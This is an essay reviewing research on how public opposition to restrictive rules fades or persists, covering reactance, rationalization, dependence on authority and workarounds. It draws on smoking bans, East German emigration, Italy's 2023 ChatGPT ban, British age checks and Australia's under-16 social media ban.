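*Turning Restriction Into Change* (Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues, 2019) came close to testing the effect of a trial directly. The researchers told 109 students in Salzburg about a campus environmental scheme, with tasks such as collecting rubbish and composting. Some students read that taking part was voluntary, some that it was compulsory, and some that it was compulsory for a six-month trial, after which the university would review it. On a scale from 1 to 5, reactance averaged 2.13 for the voluntary version and 2.28 and 2.51 for the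 two compulsory ones. The paper is inconsistent about which compulsory version scored higher, but neither differed significantly from the voluntary one.

The students' values mattered more. With or without a trial, those who cared most about the environment rated the tasks more highly when they were compulsory, and those who cared least rated them lower. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of permanence. Collecting rubbish is also a new duty, which may feel different from losing something one already enjoys.

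An earlier study of road tolls shows that reactance theory doesn't clearly predict how certainty affects opposition. In *Reactance or acceptance?*, Schade and Baum (2007) read the theory as predicting that drivers convinced a toll was coming would oppose it more than drivers who had doubts, because a certain toll is the greater threat. Dissonance theory predicted the reverse. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues describe road-pricing research that favoured dissonance theory, in which people who thought a toll was unlikely viewed it more negatively than people who thought it was probable. That agrees with Laurin's result, but if researchers can derive opposite predictions from reactance theory, neither result is a strict test of it.

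### Noticing the restriction

People may also need to be thinking about a restriction before they react against it. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) ran experiments that sometimes drew people's attention to the restrictive side of a policy and sometimes also gave them something else to occupy their minds. People reacted against the policy only when their attention was drawn to the restriction and they weren't mentally busy. Otherwise, they endorsed the policy and played down the freedom it took away.

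The 2013 result implies that people approve of a rule by default and that resenting it takes effort. In the 2012 account, by contrast, an uncertain rule provokes reactance because people might still defeat it. The two accounts would be compatible if uncertainty makes people think about what they stand to lose, as a legislative fight usually does. News coverage of a bill to ban a chatbot describes the chatbot, its users and its critics for months, but mostly stops once the ban is in force.

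Alternatives could also affect how much people think about what they lost. A good substitute might keep the loss from coming to mind, while a poor one, such as a chatbot that keeps refusing requests the old one fulfilled, would remind them of it every day. This is only a guess, because the 2013 experiments did not vary alternatives.

### What happens when a rule takes effect

Laurin had already found that people rationalize situations they are stuck with, and she suspected that people feel most stuck with a rule once it takes effect. She tested this in three field studies, published in 2018 as *Inaugurating Rationalization* and described in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science.

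One researcher used Facebook advertisements to recruit people in San Francisco for a survey about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. People who answered on the Tuesday after the ban took effect viewed it more favourably than those who answered on the Tuesday before. The two groups were different people, so they may have differed in other ways.

Laurin surveyed smokers in Ontario about a law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, and answered again later. Those who answered again after the law took effect reported doing less of their smoking in the banned places than they had the first time. Those who answered again just before it took effect did not change their estimates. Laurin interprets this as the smokers playing down how much the law affected them. Some may also have been reluctant to associate themselves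 with something newly illegal.

Her last study, whose design and analysis plan she published in advance, surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once it began, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The improvement seemed to come from the presidency feeling more real. Everyone already knew he would take office, so a change in certainty can't easily explain the result.

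The Ontario smokers also complicate the 2012 theory, under which an incomplete restriction should provoke reactance. The law was incomplete because they could still smoke at home or in the street. Likewise, San Franciscans who could no longer buy bottled water could still drink tap water. If Laurin's interpretation of these studies is right, people can rationalize a rule even when they have an alternative, at least when the alternative is lawful and the rule has taken effect.

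The 2018 studies measured people within days of a change. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, looked at a longer period. They used surveys from 2005 and 2006 that asked 49,674 Europeans in 26 countries how strongly they opposed smoking bans, on a scale from 1 to 4. According to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, three places introduced workplace bans between the surveys, and average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium but did not fall significantly in Spain.

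Spain's ban was partial and more permissive than the other two, and Granulo and his co-authors speculate that this kept the debate going. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues review similar research from Switzerland, where smoking bans gained acceptance over time in areas with strict rules and less acceptance in areas with looser ones. Both findings fit Laurin's idea that people resist an incomplete restriction more than a complete one. But Spain is a single country, and people in places that passed strict bans may already have been readier to accept them.

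The researchers then ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 people in Britain and Germany. Participants imagined either that their government would introduce a rule in a year or that it had done so a year ago, and most rated their anger at the government from 1 to 6.

| Participants | Imagined rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 719 in Britain | Higher taxes on cars, alcohol or meat | Less anger at a tax already in place; smallest difference for meat |
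| 244 in Britain | Compulsory vaccination | Less anger at a rule already in place |
| 809 in Germany | Speed limit on motorways | Less anger at a rule already in place, with a smaller difference than for vaccination |
| 600 in Britain | Ban on driving to work | Less attention to personal losses when the ban was already in place |
| 1,635 in Britain | Ban on driving to work | More resistance among people asked to write about their personal losses |
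| 622 in Britain | Ban on driving to work | Less resistance among people who read about the benefits to society |

Across the experiments, resistance was 16% lower when the rule was already in place. The result for vaccination and speed limits held whatever people thought of them in general.

These samples are much larger than Laurin's, and the researchers committed to their analyses in advance, so the basic finding deserves more confidence. But Britain has not banned driving to work, so participants who imagined a ban from last year had not lived under one. The researchers also didn't record what participants assumed about alternatives. Someone who imagines a year-old ban may imagine that she has already found another way to get to work, while someone who imagines next year's ban still has to find one. If so, part of the drop in anger would come from the alternatives people assumed they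 had. An experiment could check this by telling all participants how commuters travel under the ban.

### Why opposition fades

Researchers disagree about why people come to accept a rule once it is in force. Laurin thinks they make the best of what they can't change as a defence against feeling stuck. Granulo and his co-authors think people's attention shifts, which doesn't require them to fool themselves. Robert Böhm, one of the co-authors, says in the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) that people at first focus on losing freedom, habits and comfort, but think less about these losses after the change, which leaves more attention for the gains to society.

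Or people may learn that the rule is not as bad as they feared. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* followed Scottish bar staff through the 2006 smoking ban. Beforehand, 59% of those who smoked expected the ban to hurt business, and afterwards 22% thought it had. Their views on fairness changed much less. The share of smokers who called the ban an unfair restriction on smokers fell from 44% to 36%, which could be due to chance, and the share among non-smokers barely changed. It looks more like smokers corrected a forecast than persuaded themselves that they had never minded the ban, since that should also have made the ban seem fairer to them.

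The learning account fits drivers in Stockholm less well. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, their attitudes to the city's congestion charge became much more positive after it began, but their beliefs about its effects changed only a little. The usual explanation, that drivers had underestimated the benefits, therefore cannot fully explain the change in attitudes.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that 59% of French smokers thought the ban on smoking in public places was a good thing before it took effect, and 88% did in the first survey afterwards. All three explanations could account for this rise. The researchers also asked about a possible ban in outdoor eating areas. About 36% of smokers supported it in both surveys after the indoor ban, so greater approval of one restriction was not followed by growing support for a further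 one.

The explanations have different implications for alternatives. If people are making the best of a rule they can't escape, a workaround that gives them hope of escaping it could keep them resentful for years, however good the legal substitutes are. If people are forgetting their losses, a substitute should help most before the rule begins, when those losses seem largest. If they are learning from experience, their acceptance depends on how well the substitute works, and a disappointing one could make the rule less popular over time, as may have happened with phosphate-free detergent in Miami.

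Opposition does not always fade after a rule takes effect. *Public support for standardised packaging and policy implementation* compared European surveys from 2017 and 2023 about plain tobacco packaging, which removes branding from cigarette packs. Support was 28% more likely to have risen in countries that had introduced the rule than in those that had not. Support rose significantly in four of the eight countries that had introduced it, fell significantly in two, and showed no statistically significant change in the other two.

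### Replications and contrary results

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments. The closest is a large multi-laboratory replication of a classic dissonance experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, some by choice and some on instruction. Dissonance theory predicts that those who had a choice should shift their views more, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote, but they did not. This weakens one of the theories behind rationalization. Laurin's result could still hold without that theory, because the replication did not test what people do when a rule is inescapable.

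Some independent evidence supports the idea that losing control makes people more accepting. Knight, Tobin and Hornsey (2014), in *From fighting the system to embracing it*, found that a loss of control led people especially prone to reactance to defend the existing system more. The people most likely to resent a rule may therefore also be the most likely to come to accept it when they feel powerless.

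Thinking a restriction is justified may not prevent reactance. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, an experiment with 57 people, feelings of reactance averaged 3.78 among those who faced a legitimate restriction, 3.84 among those who faced an illegitimate one, and 2.19 in a control group that faced none. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of restriction. Still, both groups reacted strongly, which suggests that a regulator cannot count on its authority to keep people from wanting what it forbids.

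Research on vaccine mandates, the subject of a real and angry dispute, has had mixed results. In a survey and three experiments in the United States, Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021, *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*) found that requiring a vaccine made people more willing to get it than leaving them free to choose did. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021, *Vaccination policy reactance*) found in Germany and the United States that the reactance that mandates provoke can make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other COVID-19 precautions.

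Both results could be right, because the researchers looked at different behaviour. A mandate makes it hard to refuse the required vaccine, but people can still refuse a flu jab or take off their masks. Someone who cannot defy a rule directly may instead refuse things that are still optional. If an employer removes a popular chatbot from office computers, employees might all stop using it but also stop attending voluntary security training.

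## Dependence on the authority and the freedom to leave

An employee who resents her company's ban on a popular chatbot can look for a job at a company that allows it. Having this alternative to her employer may change how she sees the employer as well as the ban. If she has little hope of finding another job, she depends on her employer for her wage. Psychologists call this *outcome dependence*, which means needing a particular authority to get something important. System justification theory, which also lies behind the idea that people rationalize rules they think are certain, predicts that being stuck will make her think better of her employer, though it seems obvious that it would make her resent the ban more.

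### Why dependent people might approve of authority

Jost, Liviatan and colleagues, in *System Justification*, argue that seeing their society as fair, even when it treats them badly, helps people bear an unwelcome situation but weakens the push for change. They don't claim that everyone does this all the time. On average, disadvantaged people are less likely than better-off people to see the system as fair. Kay and Friesen, in *On Social Stability and Social Change*, argue that people are more prone to defend a system when it is under threat, when they depend on it, when they cannot escape it, and when they have little control over their own lives. People who depend on a system or cannot escape it have poor alternatives to it.

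*More than fair* (van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost, 2011) reports five studies of how dependence on an authority affects people's view of it. In three surveys covering education, politics and the law, one of which followed the same people over time, people who depended more on an authority trusted it more and were more willing to defer to it. That could happen because people come to rely on authorities they already trust, so the researchers assigned people to high or low dependence in two experiments. The more dependent people saw the authority as more legitimate, agreed more readily to its further requests, and thought they had received a better outcome, although the outcomes were identical. If this applies to AI rules, people who depend on the rule-maker may overrate what they get under its rules.

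A follow-up by van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015), *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, looked at feelings of powerlessness more generally. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor as more legitimate. Krakovsky (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, describes one of the experiments, in which some participants wrote about a time they had felt powerless and others were prompted to feel powerful. All of them then read statistics about inequality and chose between an explanation that blamed the system and one that focused on the people who were worse off. The powerless group was more likely to choose the explanation that made the inequality seem legitimate. This comparison doesn't show which group changed, because feeling powerful may have made the other group more critical.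 In another experiment, which included a neutral comparison, powerlessness made people see government authorities as more legitimate.

An employee who needs her wage has a reason to tell a survey that her boss is fair, even if she doesn't believe it. Jost and his co-authors discuss this problem in connection with a study of Bolivian schoolchildren, in which the poorest group approved of the government most. They concede that nobody can tell whether those children were sincere. But they point out that many members of disadvantaged groups favour better-off groups in tests of automatic associations, which are harder to fake. That suggests some of the approval is real, although favouring a better-off group is different from believing that a government has the right to rule.

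### A country that is hard to leave

Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010) directly studied the freedom to leave in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, 28 Canadian women read either that moving abroad would become easier in the next few years or that it would become harder. All then read about gender inequality in Canada, including that men's starting salaries were 20% higher than women's.

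An earlier master's thesis by Laurin (2008), *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, reports an experiment with the same number of women and the same claim about salaries. The women rated, from 1 to 9, how far "genuine differences between men and women" explained the salary gap. Those who had read that leaving would be hard gave an average rating of 5.23, compared with 3.07 among those who had read that it would be easy. The difference is large, about one standard deviation, but experiments with only about 14 people per group often overestimate effects. The first group also blamed unfairness in Canadian society less (5.15 compared with 6.43), though this difference could be due to chance.

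A simpler explanation is that people assume a country that is hard to leave must be fair. Laurin tried to rule this out with 62 Canadian women. Each read that either Canada or Germany was becoming hard to leave, and then read about a pay gap in one of the two countries. Laurin predicted that women would justify the Canadian gap more when Canada was hard to leave, because they might suffer from it themselves, but that their view of the German gap would not change.

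| Pay gap in | Country described as hard to leave | "Genuine differences" | "Unfairness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canada | 5.35 | 5.50 |
| Canada | Germany | 4.36 | 6.75 |
| Germany | Germany | 4.14 | 6.08 |
| Germany | Canada | 3.13 | 6.69 |

Laurin concluded that the results matched the prediction, because only the Canadian shift was statistically significant. But the women also justified the German gap more when Germany was the country that was hard to leave. The German shift is about 70% as large as the Canadian one when the changes in the two ratings are added together. A study of this size can't show that one shift is real and the other is not, so it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

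The men in the 2008 thesis provide better evidence against the idea that people simply assume inescapable countries are fair. Like the 28 women in the experiment, the 26 men came to believe that leaving Canada would be harder, but only the women changed how they explained women's lower pay. If the idea were right, the men should have changed their explanations too.

The thesis measured whether people defended Canadian society, not what they thought of the emigration limits themselves. In another of its experiments, 35 Canadians rated their support for new community programmes such as a soup kitchen and job training. Those who had read that Canada was becoming hard to leave were less supportive, with a score of 5.35 out of 7 compared with 6.00 for the others. Laurin interprets this as a sign that people who feel stuck defend things as they are. A proposed limit on AI would also be a change,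 so by the same logic, feeling stuck might make people less likely to support it before it passes and more likely to defend it once it is in force. No one appears to have tested this.

### Flood victims in five countries

Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, found the opposite of what system justification theory predicts. They asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine that a flood had hit their region and that the government had enough money to help. In some versions, the flood had damaged the student's family home and left the family short of food and other essentials. In others, the family had lost only a car used at weekends.

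The researchers also varied three other things. A government commission either met victims before writing its report or refused to meet them. The government either compensated every victim in proportion to their losses or left out farmers who had lost their only source of income. The student's own family either received money or did not. Each student read one version and then rated seven statements about the government, such as whether its decisions should be respected. The researchers averaged these ratings into a legitimacy score from 1 to 7.

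| What varied | Score when present | Score when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on government help | 3.74 | 3.97 |
| Money for the student's family | 4.08 | 3.63 |
| Victims had a say | 4.17 | 3.55 |
| Fair distribution of aid | 4.31 | 3.41 |

Dependence lowered legitimacy slightly, but only when the family received nothing. Students whose family got money rated the government about the same whether or not they had badly needed it. Dependence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores after allowing for the other factors, compared with about 12% for fair distribution. Its effect was significant in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia, and absent in France and Poland.

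That last result makes sense without any theory about justifying the system. A government that refuses to replace a weekend car has done much less harm than one that leaves a family without food. The story therefore varied both how much a refusal would hurt and how much the family needed the government. The students also did not learn whether a charity, an insurer or relatives could help instead. Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledge that some students may have expected a private insurer to pay for the car.

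### Why the findings conflict

Country could explain part of the disagreement. The studies in which dependence raised legitimacy took place mainly in the United States, and the emigration experiments in Canada. Mazepus and van Leeuwen suggest that American individualism may matter, and cite earlier work in which Hungarians justified their system less than Americans did. But country cannot explain everything. If dependent people see authority as more legitimate, poorer and less educated people should trust it more. Mazepus and van Leeuwen also cite a 2013 analysis by Mark Brandt, which tested this prediction using large surveys from the United States and many other countries. Brandt found either no substantial relationship or one that did not fit the prediction, in American data as well as elsewhere.

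However, Brandt measured income, education, class and gender, which are poor stand-ins for needing a particular authority. A poor farmer who grows his own food may depend on the government less than a well-paid civil servant does. As *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* notes, supporters of the theory now say that it concerns a low sense of power (little control over things one values), which they distinguish from low status (little prestige or respect). The distinction is reasonable, but they drew it after the survey results had gone against the theory, so it needs new tests.

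The scenario probably matters as well. American employees who depend on a supervisor see him every day and have to find a way to live with him. A student in Leiden imagining a flood has no such relationship with the government in the story and can condemn it without consequences. If people approve of authority in order to cope, as the theory holds, an imagined flood may not give them enough to cope with. But the Canadian women also only read about restrictions, and they seem to have responded as the theory predicts.

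A better experiment would keep the loss the same and vary only whether anyone else could remedy it. For AI, researchers could ask owners of small companies to imagine that a regulator has refused them a licence for a powerful model. Some would read that a second regulator could also grant the licence, and others that no one else could. Until someone runs such an experiment, the effect of dependence on legitimacy remains uncertain. Fair treatment raised legitimacy in all five countries, and by more than dependence lowered it, so a regulator would do better to listen to people than to rely on their need for its approval.

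### Exit, voice and loyalty

Freedom to leave affects who is still there to complain about an authority, even if it has no effect on what anyone thinks of it. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the example of the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, switched to lorries, and the railway could manage without their money because the state covered its losses.

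In Hirschman's account, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. Loyal members stay in the hope of putting things right, which gives them more reason to speak up. The threat of leaving can also make a complaint more effective if the organization needs the person complaining. Exit therefore weakens protest most when leaving is easy, the angriest people go first, and the authority doesn't mind losing them.

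Departures can also make support for a rule appear to grow. Suppose a company with 100 employees bans outside chatbots. Twenty employees rate the ban 1 out of 10 and the other eighty rate it 5, so the average is 4.2. If the twenty find other jobs, the average rises to 5, although nobody has changed their mind.

### East Germany

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. Many of the most dissatisfied people left, but workers rose up across the country in June 1953 even though it was still possible to leave through Berlin.

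The Wall closed the exit, but no new uprising followed. Hirschman, who returned to the case in a 1993 essay, thought that people also took the Wall as a sign that the state would crush any protest. Some critics still ended up in the West. The government let West Germany buy the freedom of political prisoners, and in 1976 it stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour there. Hirschman argued that losing these critics helped keep the East German opposition weaker than Poland's, whose dissidents had no second Polish state to move to.

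In East Germany in 1989, emigration and protest grew together. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to leave, and others answered that they were staying. Hirschman thought the mass departures had shocked more loyal citizens into speaking out. The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim later compared East German counties and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell. Departures seem to show other people that something is wrong, but when a great many people leave, they include those who would have organized the protests.

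Blocking exit doesn't reliably produce approval either. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to many of its Jewish citizens, and the Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit* notes that some of them formed dissident groups that attacked the whole regime. The article suggests that the repression may have been too severe for them to justify. They may also have kept fighting because the government had let many other Jews go, so they knew that leaving was possible.

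### What silence can mean

If few people complain about a rule, they may agree with it, they may have given up, or those who objected may have left. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* reports Aaron Kay's view that justifying a system is different from merely going along with it. Someone who feels stuck may come to believe sincerely that the rule is fair. Even an anonymous survey would then count her as a supporter, but her support could fade if she found a way out.

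The most likely explanation for silence about a limit on AI depends on who made the rule. Hardly anyone would emigrate because a government had banned a companion chatbot, so silence after a national ban is more likely to reflect agreement or resignation than departure. Employees can change jobs and chatbot users can often switch providers, so a company that counts only the complaints of those who remain will underestimate how many people objected. It could get a better estimate by asking people why they left. Silence is better evidence of consent when people could easily have complained or left.

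## Getting round a rule: bans on apps, sites and AI tools

Some employees will say nothing about a chatbot ban because they still use the chatbot on their own phones. They have no reason to complain or quit, since the ban causes them only a little inconvenience and the risk that someone will notice. A workaround can therefore reduce protest much as quitting does, except that the people who use it stay and their colleagues can see what they are doing.

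### How one person's workaround affects everyone else

A rule that is easy to get round is not necessarily more popular than a strict one, because workarounds reduce their users' losses but can also make the rule less effective. Suppose the company banned outside chatbots because staff were pasting clients' details into them. A client who hears that half the staff ignore the ban will conclude that his details are no safer than before. The manager who proposed the ban may stop defending it, even though she never used a chatbot herself.

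Employees who obey a ban have a different complaint, which is that their colleagues ignore it. For example, an employee who writes her reports unaided may finish at seven, while a colleague who uses a chatbot goes home at five. The rule makes her work longer and look slow beside him. She might have accepted the same ban if he had followed it too.

These effects depend on how many people know about the workaround. If few do, its users lose less from the ban and nobody else changes their mind about it. A newspaper report on the workaround could then reduce support for the ban even if no more people broke it.

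With some products, people who obey a ban also lose more when others evade it. A fourteen-year-old uses a social network because her friends are on it. If a ban took her whole class off the network, they would arrange their weekends some other way and she would lose fairly little. But if she closes her account and the others keep theirs, she misses the conversation.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. Researchers have studied who breaks rules and what happens to support when people learn that a policy fails, but they have done less work on the resentment of those who obey. The closest evidence so far is indirect. For example, some Indian drivers felt unfairly treated when others got exemptions from a number-plate scheme.

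### Why people obey rules they could break

Much of the recent compliance research comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when whole populations had to follow new rules at once. De Bruijn, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Theoretical Compliance*, sort explanations of compliance into five families. People may obey because it benefits them more than disobeying, given the risk of punishment. They may also obey because others do, because they think the rule is legitimate, or because they are able to do what it asks. The fifth family concerns whether the situation gives people an opportunity to break the rule. An easy workaround is one such opportunity.

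Reinders Folmer, Kuiper and van Rooij (2026), in *The People versus Behavioral Science*, measured all five in a May 2021 survey of 3,326 Dutch adults. Respondents rated how often they kept a safe distance from others in nine situations, such as at work or on public transport. The table shows how strongly some of their other answers correlated with this, from 0 for no relationship to 1 or −1 for a perfect one.

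| What respondents reported | Correlation with keeping their distance |
|---|---|
| Being practically able to keep their distance | 0.66 |
| Believing that people morally ought to | 0.61 |
| Thinking the rule effective and proportionate | 0.58 |
| Seeing others keep their distance | 0.43 |
| Feeling a general duty to obey the law | 0.35 |
| Seeing opportunities to get too close | −0.27 |
| Expecting punishment | 0.06 |

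People who saw more chances to break the rule broke it more. Seeing such chances mattered far more than fear of punishment, but much less than being able to comply or agreeing with the rule. The data are self-reported, which probably inflates some of the figures, because people who often stood too close to others have a reason to say they couldn't help it.

The survey also found that people who saw more opportunities to break the distancing rule tended to think it slightly less effective and proportionate (a correlation of −0.16), while those who saw others obeying it tended to think it more so (0.31). We would expect this if seeing people evade a rule weakens faith in it, although people who believed in the rule may also have chosen friends who did.

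The Israeli survey by de Bruijn and colleagues covered the first wave of the pandemic, when breaking the rules could mean a fine of up to 5,000 shekels or six months in prison. When the researchers considered all the explanations together, legitimacy, capacity and opportunity helped to predict compliance, but other people's behaviour and the costs and benefits of obeying did not. The Dutch link with other people's behaviour may partly reflect crowding. Respondents who saw others keeping their distance also found it easier to keep theirs (0.55), and people in an uncrowded shop would report both.

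Keeping two metres from a stranger is very different from giving up a chatbot, but the importance of people's capacity to obey suggests a second reason to offer a permitted substitute. An employee may have to chobetween obeying a ban on chatbots and meeting a deadline unless her company provides an approved one. Some people will obey even if they could get round a ban because, as *A Network Approach to Compliance* explains, they feel obliged to follow the law because it is the law, even when there is little enforcement.

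Making a rule harder to break may be unpopular in itself. When Reinders Folmer and colleagues asked how the government should get more people to comply, respondents most favoured convincing people that the rule was effective and proportionate (5.73 on a seven-point scale). Making it harder to get close to others scored 4.73, and heavier punishment scored lowest, at 3.78.

### Learning that a policy works or fails

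*Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 experiments, mostly on health and the environment, in which researchers told people that a policy works, or that it doesn't, and then measured support. Evidence that a policy works raised support by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 54%, while evidence that it doesn't work lowered support by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 44%.

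The second figure is closer to what happens when people learn that some people get round a ban, but it is less certain. It rests on ten studies with 5,078 people, compared with 35 studies with 30,858 people for the first. The reviewers also counted studies that told people about a policy's harmful side effects, so some respondents may have turned against a policy they still believed would work. Most of the studies in the review were at high risk of bias.

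*Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption* (Reynolds, Archer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that asked 7,058 people in England about policies to cut drinking, smoking and snacking. Among people who read nothing about effectiveness, 60% found the policies acceptable, compared with 63% of those who read that research showed the policy would work. Among those who were also told the size of the effect (a 10% reduction), the share was 65%, which was not significantly higher than 63%.

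In the same experiment, perceived effectiveness did not fully explain acceptance. One policy would ban corner shops from selling alcohol, cigarettes or snacks but leave shoppers free to buy them at a supermarket. People thought the alcohol and cigarette bans would work about as well as graphic warning labels on the same products, with ratings within 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Yet 44% found the alcohol ban acceptable, compared with 76% for the alcohol labels. For cigarettes, the shares were 62% and 89%. So the easy alternative of going to a supermarket did not make the bans as acceptable as labels, which restricted no sales.

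### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded. The ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had none, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment and compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access.

Many Italians started looking for a way round the ban at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), services that can make a user appear to be in another country. On Google's index of search interest, which runs from 0 to 100, Italian searches were 52.2 points above their expected level on the first working day of the ban. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the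 week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think that searches fell because people had found what they were looking for, but people who had given up would also have stopped searching. The number of Italians using one anonymity tool stayed about 9% higher than expected all week, which suggests that some people did get around the ban. Neither figure shows what share of ChatGPT's users did so.

Economists disagree about how much the ban harmed people. All the estimates come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky first found that developers who belonged to an organization were about half as likely as usual to release software in the first two working days, and then returned to normal. They suggested that the developers had lost time finding a way round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced that paper, covers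 more than 36,000 users and has quite different results. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers produced more, and were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. They found that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the newest developers, the group that seemed to gain in Kreitmeir and Raschky's replacement version, which compared four working days before the ban with four after it. A longer period gives a steadier picture of how people work, so the finding of a loss probably deserves more weight. However, the weekly estimates vary widely, with falls of roughly 8% in the first week,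 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth, and only the first clearly differs from zero.

The two teams also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither was a lawful substitute during the ban, because Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude launched in Europe in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, was available throughout. If many developers had switched to it, the ban should have done less damage to projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supports. Productivity fell by 5.2% in those projects and 8.5% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

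Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs did not distort their results, because the estimates were similar for the first week alone, when they thought few people would have had a VPN. That test is weak, since searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many developers did evade the ban, the true loss to those who could not would be greater than 6.4%.

The Italian ban also gives some evidence on lawful substitutes such as manuals and online forums. It cut the rate at which moderately experienced developers took up specialized programming languages by 64.5% and languages for low-level system software by 50.1%. It had no significant effect on their uptake of general-purpose languages such as Python, for which tutorials are plentiful. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that people miss a chatbot most where they have few other ways to learn. But the uptake of web languages also fell, by 30.8%,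 even though beginners can find many free lessons in them.

None of these studies measured what Italians thought of the ban. Developers complained online that they had lost a tool they used every day, but nobody compared the opinions of people who got round the ban with those of people who did without the tool.

### Age checks in Britain

Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required websites that carry pornography to check that their British visitors are adults. A visitor's own statement that she is over 18 is not enough (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, 2026).

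VPN use rose at once, as VPN searches had in Italy. According to Ofcom, which enforces the act, about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps in Britain before the checks began. That rose to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to about 900,000 by November, so about a third of the increase lasted at least three months. Ofcom's figures don't show why people used a VPN, and some will have been adults who didn't want to give a pornography site their identity documents.

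Aylo, which owns Pornhub, said the site's traffic from Britain had fallen by 77%. Aylo opposes this kind of age check, so it has an interest in showing that visitors go to sites that ignore the law. The figure also overstates the fall, because visitors using a VPN may appear to be in another country.

Despite the surge, the rules stayed popular in their first days. A YouGov poll taken just after the checks began found 69% of Britons in favour, although more than half expected the checks to do little to keep under-18s away from pornography. Many people evidently support a rule they think is easy to escape, perhaps because they see it as a statement about what children should be able to watch, or think that stopping some children is worth the trouble.

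### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The duty falls on the companies, so a child who keeps an account isn't breaking the law.

The best evidence on the results of Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s comes from a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Its first report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), covers the first three months. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to *Most Australian under-16s' social media accounts unaffected by ban, regulator says* (Sinha, 2026). More than eight in ten were still using social media, and most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, according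 to a Reuters report carried by FBC News (2026).

The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reports an earlier eSafety figure that was much more favourable to the government, with account ownership falling from 49.7% to 31.3%. The figure appears to come from a survey of parents about six weeks after the ban began, which eSafety described in *Under the new age restrictions*. The later study found that parents had become less aware of their children's habits. If children were hiding accounts, a survey of parents would make the ban look more effective than it was.

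eSafety attributed the limited results mainly to the platforms' ineffective age checks, and most children who already had accounts kept them or opened new ones. In Italy, by contrast, the authority cut off everyone, and users had to find a way back. When a company doesn't enforce a rule, getting round it takes almost no effort, and a parent who made her daughter close an account has good reason to feel foolish.

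There is less evidence on where children went instead. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, notes that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which the ban does not cover, but this figure alone can't show how many moved there because of the ban. Holt also notes that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. This is unsurprising, since most children still had the social media that a chatbot might have replaced.

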